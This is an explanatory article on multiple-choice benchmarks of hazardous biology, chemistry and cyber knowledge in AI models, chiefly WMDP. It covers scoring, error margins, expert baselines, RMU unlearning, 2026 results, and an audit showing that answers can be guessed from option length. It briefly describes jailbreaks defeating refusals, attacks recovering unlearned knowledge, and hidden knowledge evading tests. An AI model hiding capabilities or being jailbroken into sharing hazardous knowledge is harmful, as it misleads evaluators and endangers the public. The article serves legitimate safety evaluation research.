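# Multiple-choice tests of hazardous expert knowledge in AI models: how they are built, how they leak and what their scores predict

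## What a hazardous-knowledge test is and how it is scored

A hazardous-knowledge test is an exam for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It covers subjects in which expert knowledge could help someone cause mass harm, mainly virology, the chemistry of toxic compounds and offensive hacking. Specialists write the questions and correct answers, and a program grades the model's answers. A *question bank* is a fixed set of these questions with an answer key, so evaluators can score many models the same way. An *item* is a single question with its answer options and correct answer.

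AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside research groups also run them. Companies cite the results in the technical reports for new models to support claims about how dangerous the models are. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked for published biological tests from eight AI developers and found that four had released no information on whether they ran any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

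### Why evaluators ask questions

Evaluators want to know whether a person with bad intentions could build a weapon with a model's help. Testing this directly would be a crime and, if the attempt succeeded, would produce the weapon. Less dangerous tests can also run into legal restrictions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, accept that a developer may have no human scores for comparison if the task would require people to make prohibited substances. In one of their example entries, the questions fall under US export controls, so the developer would have to check the legal status of everyone who took the test.

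A collection of truly sensitive questions and answers would be useful to an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason its public question bank on biology, chemistry and hacking instead covers knowledge close to the sensitive material. Such a bank is a *proxy* because it tests knowledge that is harmless enough to measure and should rise and fall with the dangerous knowledge that cannot be measured directly.

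Once a question bank exists, using it is inexpensive because a program can mark thousands of answers without an expert. Anyone with the bank can also repeat the test on a newer model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of what happens when developers remove dangerous texts from a model's training data, uses multiple choice for these reasons but acknowledges the format's known limits. Ho and Berg think question banks are the only kind of test that makes it easy to compare results numerically over time and across companies.

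### From a score to a harm

Inferring danger from a model's score requires three assumptions. The first is that the model answers correctly because it has the knowledge. Correct answers could also come from luck, a *shortcut* (a clue in the wording or length of the options) or *contamination* (the presence of the items, or of text that gives away their answers, in the model's training data or in sources it can look up). The second is that the model can pass on its knowledge in a form that improves what a person manages to do. The third is that a person with that help can complete everything else an attack requires.

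Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, takes the position of someone who runs an AI company and has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose the model does well on questions that a web search can't answer. The UK's AI Safety Institute used such a set in 2024 and found that the best models matched biology PhD students who had an hour per question and free use of the web. These questions still test knowledge, whereas laboratory work requires adapting a written procedure to one's own room and equipment. A model could recall many obscure facts and be no help with that. So the company commissions a harder test, in which the model must work out why a procedure failed. Even if the model passes, a beginner may not know what to ask it, or may lack the *tacit knowledge* to act on its advice, meaning practical know-how that people rarely write down, such as troubleshooting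 habits and manual skill. A laboratory trial with beginners would address that objection, but some experts would still have others.

People disagree about how much protection the missing know-how gives. One commenter on Righetti's essay, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, called it a very thin line of defence and thought that many people with science degrees could teach a layperson the basics. Ho and Berg report that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons point to manual skill and the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely cover either. Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics somewhat overrate manual skill, and acknowledge that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories.

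Other kinds of test address other parts of the chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups biological tests by method into benchmarks (which include question banks), red-teaming and controlled studies with people. A benchmark can also require open-ended answers, which are closer to real use, but an expert or a second model has to mark them, partly by judgement. In an agent task, the model carries out a job of many steps with software tools, so the result shows what it can do as well as what it knows. Red-teamers act as attackers who question the model freely, change their approach when it refuses, and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. A controlled study gives some people a model and others only the internet, and the difference in their results is the *uplift*. Only controlled studies directly measure how much a model's knowledge helps people, and they are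 slow and expensive.

The link between a model's score and its user's score should be measured separately, because the two can differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners given access to several models often did worse than the models did alone.

### Three answer formats

In the *single-answer format* the model picks one option, usually from four. A school-level example:

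> Which gas do green plants take in for photosynthesis?
> A. Oxygen
> B. Carbon dioxide
> C. Nitrogen
> D. Helium

The key is B. A model that guesses blindly scores 25% on a bank of such items.

In the *multiple-response format* the model must mark every true statement and no false one:

> Which of these statements about water are true?
> 1. Its molecules contain hydrogen.
> 2. Ice sinks in it.
> 3. Table salt dissolves in it.
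> 4. It is a metal.

The correct answer is 1 and 3, and under strict marking only that exact pair earns the point. A model that guesses true or false at random for each of $k$ statements gets them all right with probability $1/2^k$, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten. Knowing that at least one statement is true raises the chance for four statements from 1 in 16 to 1 in 15. Zhang and colleagues used items with four to ten statements.

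The format also penalizes partial knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets 66% of four-statement items right but 35% of ten-statement items. To reduce this penalty, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many marks one would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Some test designers have found multiple-response items harder for models than open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that fluent writing can make up for limited knowledge on open-ended questions.

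In the *cloze format* the model never sees the options side by side:

> Question: Which planet is nearest the Sun?
> Answer: ___

The program fills the blank with "Mercury", then separately with "Venus", "Earth" and "Mars", and reads off how probable the model finds each one. The most probable candidate counts as the model's answer, so with four candidates blind chance is again about 25%. A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next fragment of text, or token, and the score of a candidate answer $a$ after a question $x$ is the sum of the logarithms over its tokens:

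$$\ell(a) = \sum_j \log P(a^j \mid x, a^{<j})$$

Every extra token lowers this sum, so the raw score favours short answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5 and a three-token answer 0.125, even though the model is equally sure of each token. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. One divides the score by the number of characters in the answer. The other subtracts the score the answer gets without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

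Cloze scoring suits models that have not been trained to follow instructions, because they may fail to answer with a letter. It also makes the order of the options irrelevant, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains. It does not work with an option such as "none of the above", and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for scoring language models, describes this limit as absolute.

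These choices can change which model ranks higher. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups and got largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The set-ups differed in several respects besides the format, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone. In their wider comparison, cloze scoring gave the clearer signal for small models, and lettered options became more competitive as models grew.

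### Guessing and the margin of error

A score of 84% on four-option items does not mean that the model knew 84% of the answers. Suppose it knows a share $s$ of them and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then $s + (1-s)/4$, and solving for $s$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$s = \frac{a - 1/4}{3/4}$$

Qian and colleagues adjust a score $a$ for a chance rate $b$ with the formula $(a-b)/(1-b)$, and set negative results to zero. When $b$ is 0.25, a score of 0.84 becomes 0.59/0.75, or about 0.79. With four-statement multiple-response items, where $b$ is 0.0625, the same score becomes 0.83.

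The correction is exact only if the model guesses at random among all four options when it doesn't know the answer. If it can always rule out two of them, it will guess right half the time, and an accuracy of 84% then means it knows 68% of the answers. The corrected figure of 79% is therefore too high for a question bank whose wrong options are easy to spot.

There is also the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a bank as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the authors might have written, much as a pollster treats respondents. When each item is simply right or wrong, a score $p$ on $n$ items has the standard error

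$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The biology part of the WMDP bank has 1,273 items. A score of 84% on it has a standard error of 1.03 percentage points, hence a margin of about 2 points either way. The chemistry part has 408 items, and a score of 66% there has a margin of about 4.6 points. Correcting for guessing stretches the margin along with the score, so the 2 points on the biology part become 2.7.

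Miller's formula for independent items understates the standard error when items come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error corrected for grouping was three times the uncorrected one; on another, it was only a tenth larger. The formula could also understate the error for a question bank with several items drawn from the same paper or laboratory procedure.

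If two models both score near 84% on the 1,273 biology items, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, assuming their scores are independent. But both models answered the same items, and models tend to miss the same ones. If their item-by-item scores correlate at 0.5, Miller's paired method narrows the margin to about 2 points. Evaluators have mostly skipped such calculations and reported scores as exact, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for doing them. These margins don't account for a leaked answer key or wording that gives away the answer, which push scores in one direction however many items the test has.

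### Expert baselines

Even a precise score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual one is an *expert baseline*, the score of human specialists on the same items under stated conditions. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how many people took part, what exactly they were expert in, how much time they had, what they could look up and what incentive they had to try hard.

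Time limits, access to tools and motivation can each move the human baseline. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The beginners had up to an hour and a half on the comparable tests, so comparisons between the two groups partly reflect the different time limits. Righetti describes a laboratory-troubleshooting test by the research company FutureHouse in which people could use tools and the models could not, which favours the people. Unmotivated experts set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

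An expert baseline depends on who counts as an expert and which questions they answer. A virologist facing a question on bacterial genetics is closer to a well-read outsider, so the baseline will be higher if specialists answer only questions in their own field than if everyone answers the whole set. Small groups also make the baseline less precise. In a fictional report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show good practice, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model scoring 70% would beat that average but still fall inside the interval.

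Evaluators often don't report the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and text, a neighbouring field. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. For chemistry and biology, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

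### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators can use a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability (*ruling out*) or a high score to show that it has one (*ruling in*). Question banks are much better at ruling out. Picking the right option is easier than doing the work, so a model that fails the questions would probably fail at the work too, but passing them doesn't show that it would succeed. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score on their own bank likely lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

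McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer might write down in advance how it will interpret a score. In their example, beginners with some university science score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or higher is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer must test further. On a bank of 408 items, a score of 58% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so a model could fall below the threshold by chance.

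Ruling out a dangerous capability also assumes that if a model does not show the capability in testing, it likely cannot cause harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies this assumption in many arguments for a system's safety. The assumption fails when testers did not get the model's best performance. A model may refuse to answer, and the refusal may count as a wrong answer. Developers may have trained it to suppress knowledge that a determined user can recover. Better prompts, search tools or more computing time may raise its score months after release. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report which safeguards were active during a test and how hard the testers tried to bypass them.

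Righetti saw a practical problem in this asymmetry. As models pass the easy tests, companies write harder ones, and models might reach expert level on every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Less than a year later, Ho and Berg found that most of the public biology banks were close to *saturation*, the point at which models score so high that a bank no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated bank can no longer rule anything out for the leading models, and Ho and Berg call such high scores highly ambiguous.

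## WMDP: a public question bank built around what could not be published

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). More than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and companies took part. The current version has 3,668 items: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each item has four options and one correct answer, and anyone can download the bank with its answer key.

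Most tests of dangerous capabilities were private at the time, and Li and colleagues thought this held back research. Outsiders could not use them to compare ways of making models safer. Each test also covered only a few routes to a weapon, so a model that failed it might still help with another route. Li and colleagues wanted a broad test that any researcher could run automatically, and multiple choice made that possible. The bank cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question.

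The bank had 4,157 items when Li and colleagues launched it. By the time their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year, they had dropped 247 items in biology, 238 in cybersecurity and 4 in chemistry, for reasons that are not clear. The cut changes scores slightly. Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in most of their experiments, got 65.5% on the original biology part and 63.7% on the revised one.

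### From threat models to questions

The specialists first drew up a *threat model* for each field, describing the steps an attacker would take and what the attacker would need to know at each one. They then wrote questions that an attacker might face while carrying out those steps.

The biology threat model runs from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release, and test results feed back into the design. It concentrates on agents that spread from person to person, because Li and colleagues expected advances in bioengineering to increase that danger most. For the release stage, they included the history of past weapons programmes but left out further information about agents that could cause a pandemic, which they considered too sensitive. A biology score therefore covers little of that stage. They describe much of the construction material as knowledge that a person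 with little skill could find through routine online searches.

WMDP divides a cyberattack into four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, delivering the attack, and keeping control of the system unnoticed. In the first release, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity items (65%) covered the second stage, and only 21 covered information-gathering. Li and colleagues emphasized the second stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack. Once someone has packaged a working exploit, people with much less skill can use it. About half of all the cybersecurity items asked the model to interpret code or network data, so this part of the bank tests reading skill as well as recall.

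The chemistry threat model covers obtaining materials and then making, purifying, checking, transporting and using a compound. The largest group of items, 130 of the original 412, tests general knowledge of the compounds and their properties. A good chemistry student would presumably know some of this, which makes the chemistry score harder to read as a sign of danger.

A would-be attacker may be held back more by a lack of equipment and materials than by a lack of knowledge, in which case a knowledge test would measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues answer that automated and outsourced laboratory work may remove some of these obstacles, and that certain knowledge helps people get around them. They also argue that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. This last argument works only if some attempts get past the obstacles, because extra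 knowledge makes no difference if every attempt is stopped.

### Three levels of hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three colour-coded levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what a cell's parts do or what ransomware is. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and the prerequisite skills for research on software vulnerabilities. All the WMDP items come from the yellow level, although Li and colleagues care about the red level.

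To make yellow items informative about red knowledge, the writers looked for three kinds of connection:

- **Precursors** are things a person would normally learn first. Published research on how known pathogens might become more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones.
- **Neighbours** are close to the dangerous knowledge in subject. Questions about making or obtaining chemicals range from harmless to highly sensitive, so the writers chose some near the boundary.
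- **Components** are parts of a larger whole. A cyberweapon has several parts that do different jobs, and a question can deal with one of them alone.

The writers also preferred knowledge that is useful mainly for attacks, because they expected researchers to use the bank to remove knowledge from models. Removing knowledge of laboratory safety, for example, would do harm.

The connection between yellow and red knowledge is easier to defend for people than for language models. A person who can do the advanced work has almost always learned the basics, so someone who fails on the precursors is unlikely to know the rest. A model learns from whatever text its developer collected. If the developer removed the most dangerous documents but kept ordinary virology papers, the model could do well on yellow questions and know very little red material. A model is less likely to know the red material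 without the yellow, because documents on the dangerous work usually assume the basics and often repeat them. A low score is therefore better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

### Keeping sensitive questions out

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each item. In a separate review, specialists used their own judgement of the risks to flag sensitive questions, which the project removed immediately.

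Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, where two more specialists judged whether each item contained sensitive information. Outside lawyers then helped assess the bank against two sets of US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. These rules can apply to technical information as well as physical goods, so publishing a question and its answer may count as an export.

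In this procedure, experts judge one question at a time. This works well for catching a single answer that nobody should publish, but less well for judging the whole collection, which shows readers which subjects specialists considered important to an attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could serve as a roadmap for misuse and offer the screening as their main protection. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to include, and left out some that they thought they could not list publicly.

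Screening also made the bank a less direct test of the knowledge needed to build a weapon, because reviewers removed questions that came too close to it. Li and colleagues therefore needed evidence that scores on the published questions still tracked knowledge of the material they had left out.

### The test with 122 withheld questions

They got that evidence from 122 biology questions that they had removed during the review as too sensitive and kept as a private test. If WMDP is a good proxy, a model's scores on the public and private questions should be close, and should fall together when the model loses knowledge.

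In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, which has about 7 billion adjustable parameters, and on the larger Yi-34B. The revised version keeps the Zephyr-7B comparison. They measured accuracy on both sets before and after *unlearning* (training meant to make a model lose a body of knowledge). The two scores were similar before unlearning and fell to similar levels after it. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

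The result does show that unlearning affected more sensitive knowledge as well as answers to the published questions. However, the comparison is weak evidence that the public score tracks dangerous knowledge in general.

One reason is that the private set has only 122 items. At a score near 64%, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way. The gap between the private and public scores has a margin of about 9 points, so the two scores could look similar even if the model's true ability on the two sets differed noticeably. Testing one model before and after training also gives only two data points. Evaluators would need to test many models with different training and abilities to find out whether the public score predicts the private one.

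The two sets also came from the same project and use the same four-option format. If the writers tended to make correct answers longer or more detailed than wrong ones, this would raise the scores on both sets equally. The scores would then be similar because models could use the same shortcut on both sets. The next section describes evidence that WMDP-Bio contains such shortcuts.

A simpler possible explanation for the fall after unlearning is that the model lost most of its knowledge of virology. The same training reduced Zephyr-7B to about chance on ordinary virology questions from a general exam, and a model with so little knowledge left will fail nearly any test of the subject, sensitive or not. If a shared fall in scores is enough to make a test a proxy for the private items, an ordinary virology exam would also have counted as one.

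Finally, the private items are probably closer to the yellow level than to the worst of the red. Specialists wrote them for a bank they intended to publish, and reviewers later judged them too sensitive to include. The comparison therefore covers a small increase in sensitivity and doesn't extend to the detailed knowledge someone would need to produce a weapon.

A small model that anyone could download in 2024 answered the withheld questions about as well as the public ones. A score of 64% corresponds to knowing about half the answers after correction for guessing. Keeping these questions private prevented the bank from drawing attention to the information, but if shortcuts don't explain the scores, the model already had a good part of it.

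### Unlearning as the bank's second purpose

Li and colleagues built WMDP to help researchers measure hazardous knowledge in models and remove it. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a cleverly written prompt, known as a jailbreak. If the knowledge were gone, a jailbreak could not extract it. Researchers working on removal had lacked a public test of whether a method removed the hazardous knowledge and left the rest intact.

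A good result therefore means that the model's WMDP score falls to about chance while its scores on other tests stay the same. Li and colleagues checked the other scores with both a conversation test and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school, university and professional subjects.

Their method changes the model's internal *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It uses hazardous text to teach the model what to forget and ordinary text to teach it what to keep. The training minimises a combined penalty:

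$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their normal values, so that later parts of the model can no longer make good use of them. The retain term does the opposite for ordinary text. It compares the activations of the model in training, $M_{\text{updated}}$, with those of an untouched copy, $M_{\text{frozen}}$:

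$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x) \rVert^2$$

This penalty is zero if the model processes ordinary text exactly as before, and it grows with the square of any difference. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of keeping the model's other knowledge relative to removing the hazardous part. In the first version of the method, the forget term moved activations towards those the model would produce if told it was a novice in the subject. The revised method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), instead makes the activations on hazardous text unusually large.

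This training did not include the WMDP questions, but for biology it did include the research papers that the question writers had used to produce them. This is a fair test of whether forgetting extends from a text to questions about it. It is less informative about hazardous knowledge in papers that neither the question writers nor the training covered.

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 52% and 8%. In experiments with the first version of the method, the overall score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and the college biology score barely changed. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. For example, one lowered the WMDP-Bio score by only 6 points and the MMLU score by 13.

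The method severely damaged knowledge close to its target, though. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 22.9% with the first version of the method and to 25.9% with RMU, both close to chance. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so the model lost knowledge that a student or nurse might want along with the expert knowledge that worried Li and colleagues. The likely cause is the choice of texts. The training used specialist biology papers as the material to forget and general Wikipedia articles as the material to remember, so it did nothing to preserve basic virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to preserve such knowledge, but the method worked better when the two sets of text were very different.

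Because of these side effects, the researchers did not try unlearning on chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The researchers suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals and virologists.

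They also checked whether the model had merely learned to hide its answers. They trained a simple classifier to identify the correct option from the model's internal activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. But a low score after such training does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone, because some of it may survive in a form that the tests miss and further training can bring back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats reduced WMDP scores as a proxy that does not demonstrate complete or robust removal.

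Other researchers have since made WMDP a standard test for unlearning methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) proposes a new method and still uses the original combination of Zephyr-7B, WMDP and MMLU. This makes new methods easy to compare with old ones, but Zephyr-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so a method that works on Zephyr-7B may not work on current models.

*RippleBench* (2025) uses the biology items to study the kind of side effect that Li and colleagues found in virology. It extracted 584 topics from the 1,273 items and ranked 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each topic from closest to most distant. A program then wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles, which researchers can use to measure how far the damage from unlearning spreads beyond the hazardous topic. Automatic writing skewed the answer positions, so B or C is correct in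 82% of the questions and a model that always chose C would score 44%. The skew matters little when comparing the same model before and after unlearning, but it makes the absolute scores misleading.

### What low and high scores mean

A high score does not show that a model could help build a weapon, so Li and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which models need more thorough testing. Models that score above some threshold would then be tested further, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help from them.

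Li and colleagues describe limits of the bank that give further reasons for caution about high scores. Many biology questions came from open-access papers, which were probably also in the models' training data. A model could recognise the right option from a memorised sentence without understanding the subject. The questions also don't test whether a model would give a user its knowledge in a helpful form when the user needed it. Li and colleagues propose writing future questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them. Such a bank would need new questions for each generation of models, which would make scores harder to compare over time.

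Low scores are more informative than high scores, but only for the subjects that WMDP covers. The bank deliberately omits the most sensitive areas, and its questions stay fixed as threats change.

The bank's two purposes conflict. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if nobody has tried to lower the score. But if a developer has trained the model to do badly on these subjects and used WMDP to choose the training method, a low score partly reflects that effort. To find out how much knowledge remains, the developer would need a different test, preferably with questions in another format by other writers. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone after unlearning could create a false sense of safety.

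### WMDP scores in 2026

Developers and governments were still using the bank in 2026. The UK government's public library of model tests includes a ready-to-run version, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, with all 3,668 items. Amazon has reported WMDP scores for its models. In May 2026, Meta published its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* to support the release of Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters. The report gives WMDP results for four models whose weights anyone can download.

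| Models | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, 2024 | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| Yi-34B, 2024 | 76.3% | 45.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 81.6% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Four open models tested by Meta, 2026 | 78.1–86.4% | 61.4–70.5% | 64.6–76.5% |

The 2024 figures come from the first release of the bank, so small differences between the years mean little. The testing methods also differed. Li and colleagues took the most probable of the four letters as a model's answer, while Meta let its models write up to 65,536 tokens, which left ample room to reason before choosing an option. Some of the improvement may come from this extra reasoning.

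GPT-4 was among the strongest models in early 2024. By 2026, open models matched it in biology and clearly beat it in chemistry and cybersecurity. The best of Meta's four models scored 5 points above GPT-4 in biology, 17 in chemistry and 19 in cybersecurity. Biology scores had the least room to rise because they started close to the top of the scale, and they are now close to saturation.

Meta also gave the same four models hands-on hacking tasks, so its report allows a rough check of whether WMDP scores predict practical skill. One set of tasks, Cybench, has 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Another set used ten practice machines from the training website Hack The Box, and a model had to complete a series of steps to take control of each one.

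| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench challenges solved | Average share of Hack The Box steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

The model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. On the practice machines, however, the two models with the higher WMDP scores completed more of the steps. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and a gap of four challenges out of 40 could be luck. Refusals may also have affected the results. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave only general advice instead of carrying out an attack.

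The absolute results are clearer. The four models answered 61% to 71% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, but none took full control of any of the ten machines, even though Meta told them what kinds of weakness were present and let them continue after a failed step. This fits the warning by Li and colleagues about high scores, at least for models of this strength with basic tools.

Some developers now use only part of the bank. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a large open model, uses WMDP's chemistry questions to test knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. For biological knowledge it uses four other question banks, including three in the multiple-response format. Beam scored 48.5% on one of these, a molecular biology test, and the best of the 13 models compared scored 59.3%. This test leaves much more room to distinguish between models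 than WMDP-Bio, on which Meta's weakest model scored 78.1%.

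## An audit of WMDP-Bio: answering without reading the question

A WMDP-Bio score is evidence of biology knowledge only if a model needs that knowledge to earn it. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, includes an audit of whether models do need it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute had trained models on text that excluded papers about dangerous biology. When they set out to measure how little the models knew, they found that the test's answers were easy to guess.

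Always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%, compared with about 25% if length were unrelated to correctness. This is probably because experts qualify the correct answer to make it indisputable and take less care over the wrong ones. The usual correction for guessing assumes a floor of 25%, so it would convert the 46% score into an estimate that 28% of the answers were known.

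Zephyr-7B scored 63.7%, which by the usual correction for guessing meant that it knew about half the answers. If it picked the longest option whenever it didn't know, a strategy that scores 46% by itself, it knew only about a third. That estimate is pessimistic, because Zephyr-7B may not guess this way.

O'Brien's team then removed the question from each item and showed three larger models only the options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the published bank, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out. All three models got the same 405 items right (31.81% of the bank). If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 items, so many of the clues must be in the items themselves.

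The cybersecurity part of WMDP may have the same weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of its questions after unlearning. An attack on the unlearned model raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of the accuracy that such attacks restore may come from a recovered ability to guess rather than from recovered knowledge.

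### Two cleaner sets

The first cleaner set keeps 868 items and leaves out the 405 shortcut items, which all three models answered correctly from the options alone. It removes these items whatever the clue was, but an item stays if even one model failed, so weaker clues remain. Subtracting the removed items from the full results shows that the three models got 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining items right from the options alone, which is close to chance. These scores are low partly because the same models' answers determined which items were removed. A different model might use clues that these three did not.

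The second set uses the cloze format with a length adjustment, so a model can't pick the longest option or the odd one out. It excludes 197 items that OpenAI's o3 model identified as making sense only when the options are shown, so 1,076 items remain.

The table gives scores for four models that anyone can download and three that O'Brien's team trained, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | Other 868 items | Cloze set |
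|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| 6.9B, unfiltered data | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| 6.9B, weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | about chance |
| 6.9B, strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | about chance |

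The unfiltered 6.9B model got 297 of the 405 shortcut items right (73%) and 375 of the other 868 (43%), for a total of 672 of 1,273, or 52.79%. Its overall score therefore averages a good result on about a third of the bank and a poor one on the rest. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher than this model even though it wasn't shown the questions.

Removing the shortcut items lowers every score, but the seven models with unfiltered data in the comparison, including two versions not shown here, rank in the same order on the remaining 868 items as on the full bank. The order does change on the cloze set. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered 6.9B model by 8 points on the full bank and by 9 on the 868 items, but the two are level in the cloze format.

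### Models that never read the papers

The filtered models can be used to check WMDP-Bio because documents on its subject were filtered out of their training data. O'Brien's team began with the research papers behind the test's questions and had a model extract specialist terms from them. After refinement, the list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped any training document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless.

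The filters had almost no effect on general knowledge. The weak-filter model scored 44.74% on MMLU, against 45.70% for the unfiltered model. A valid test of the missing biology should therefore show that the filtered model knows little about this subject, even though the two models are alike in most other respects.

On the full bank, the strong-filter model still scored 39.91%. After the usual correction for guessing, that would equal knowing a fifth of the answers, although always picking the longest option scores higher. On the 868 cleaner items it scored 34.68%, or about an eighth of the answers after the same correction. Its scores on the two parts combine to 39.3%, so one of the three published figures is slightly off. In the cloze format, the filtered models scored at about chance.

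Scores on the cleaner sets therefore better reflect the ignorance that the filter was meant to produce. The remaining 10 points above chance on the 868 items could come from weaker clues in the options. They could also come from real knowledge, because the filter left ordinary biology in the training data and probably missed some specialist papers.

A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biological terms filtered out. Both gained about 2 points on the cleaner items, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. In another test, the filtered models did well on new biology questions when given the summary of the relevant paper, so they could handle such questions but lacked the facts.

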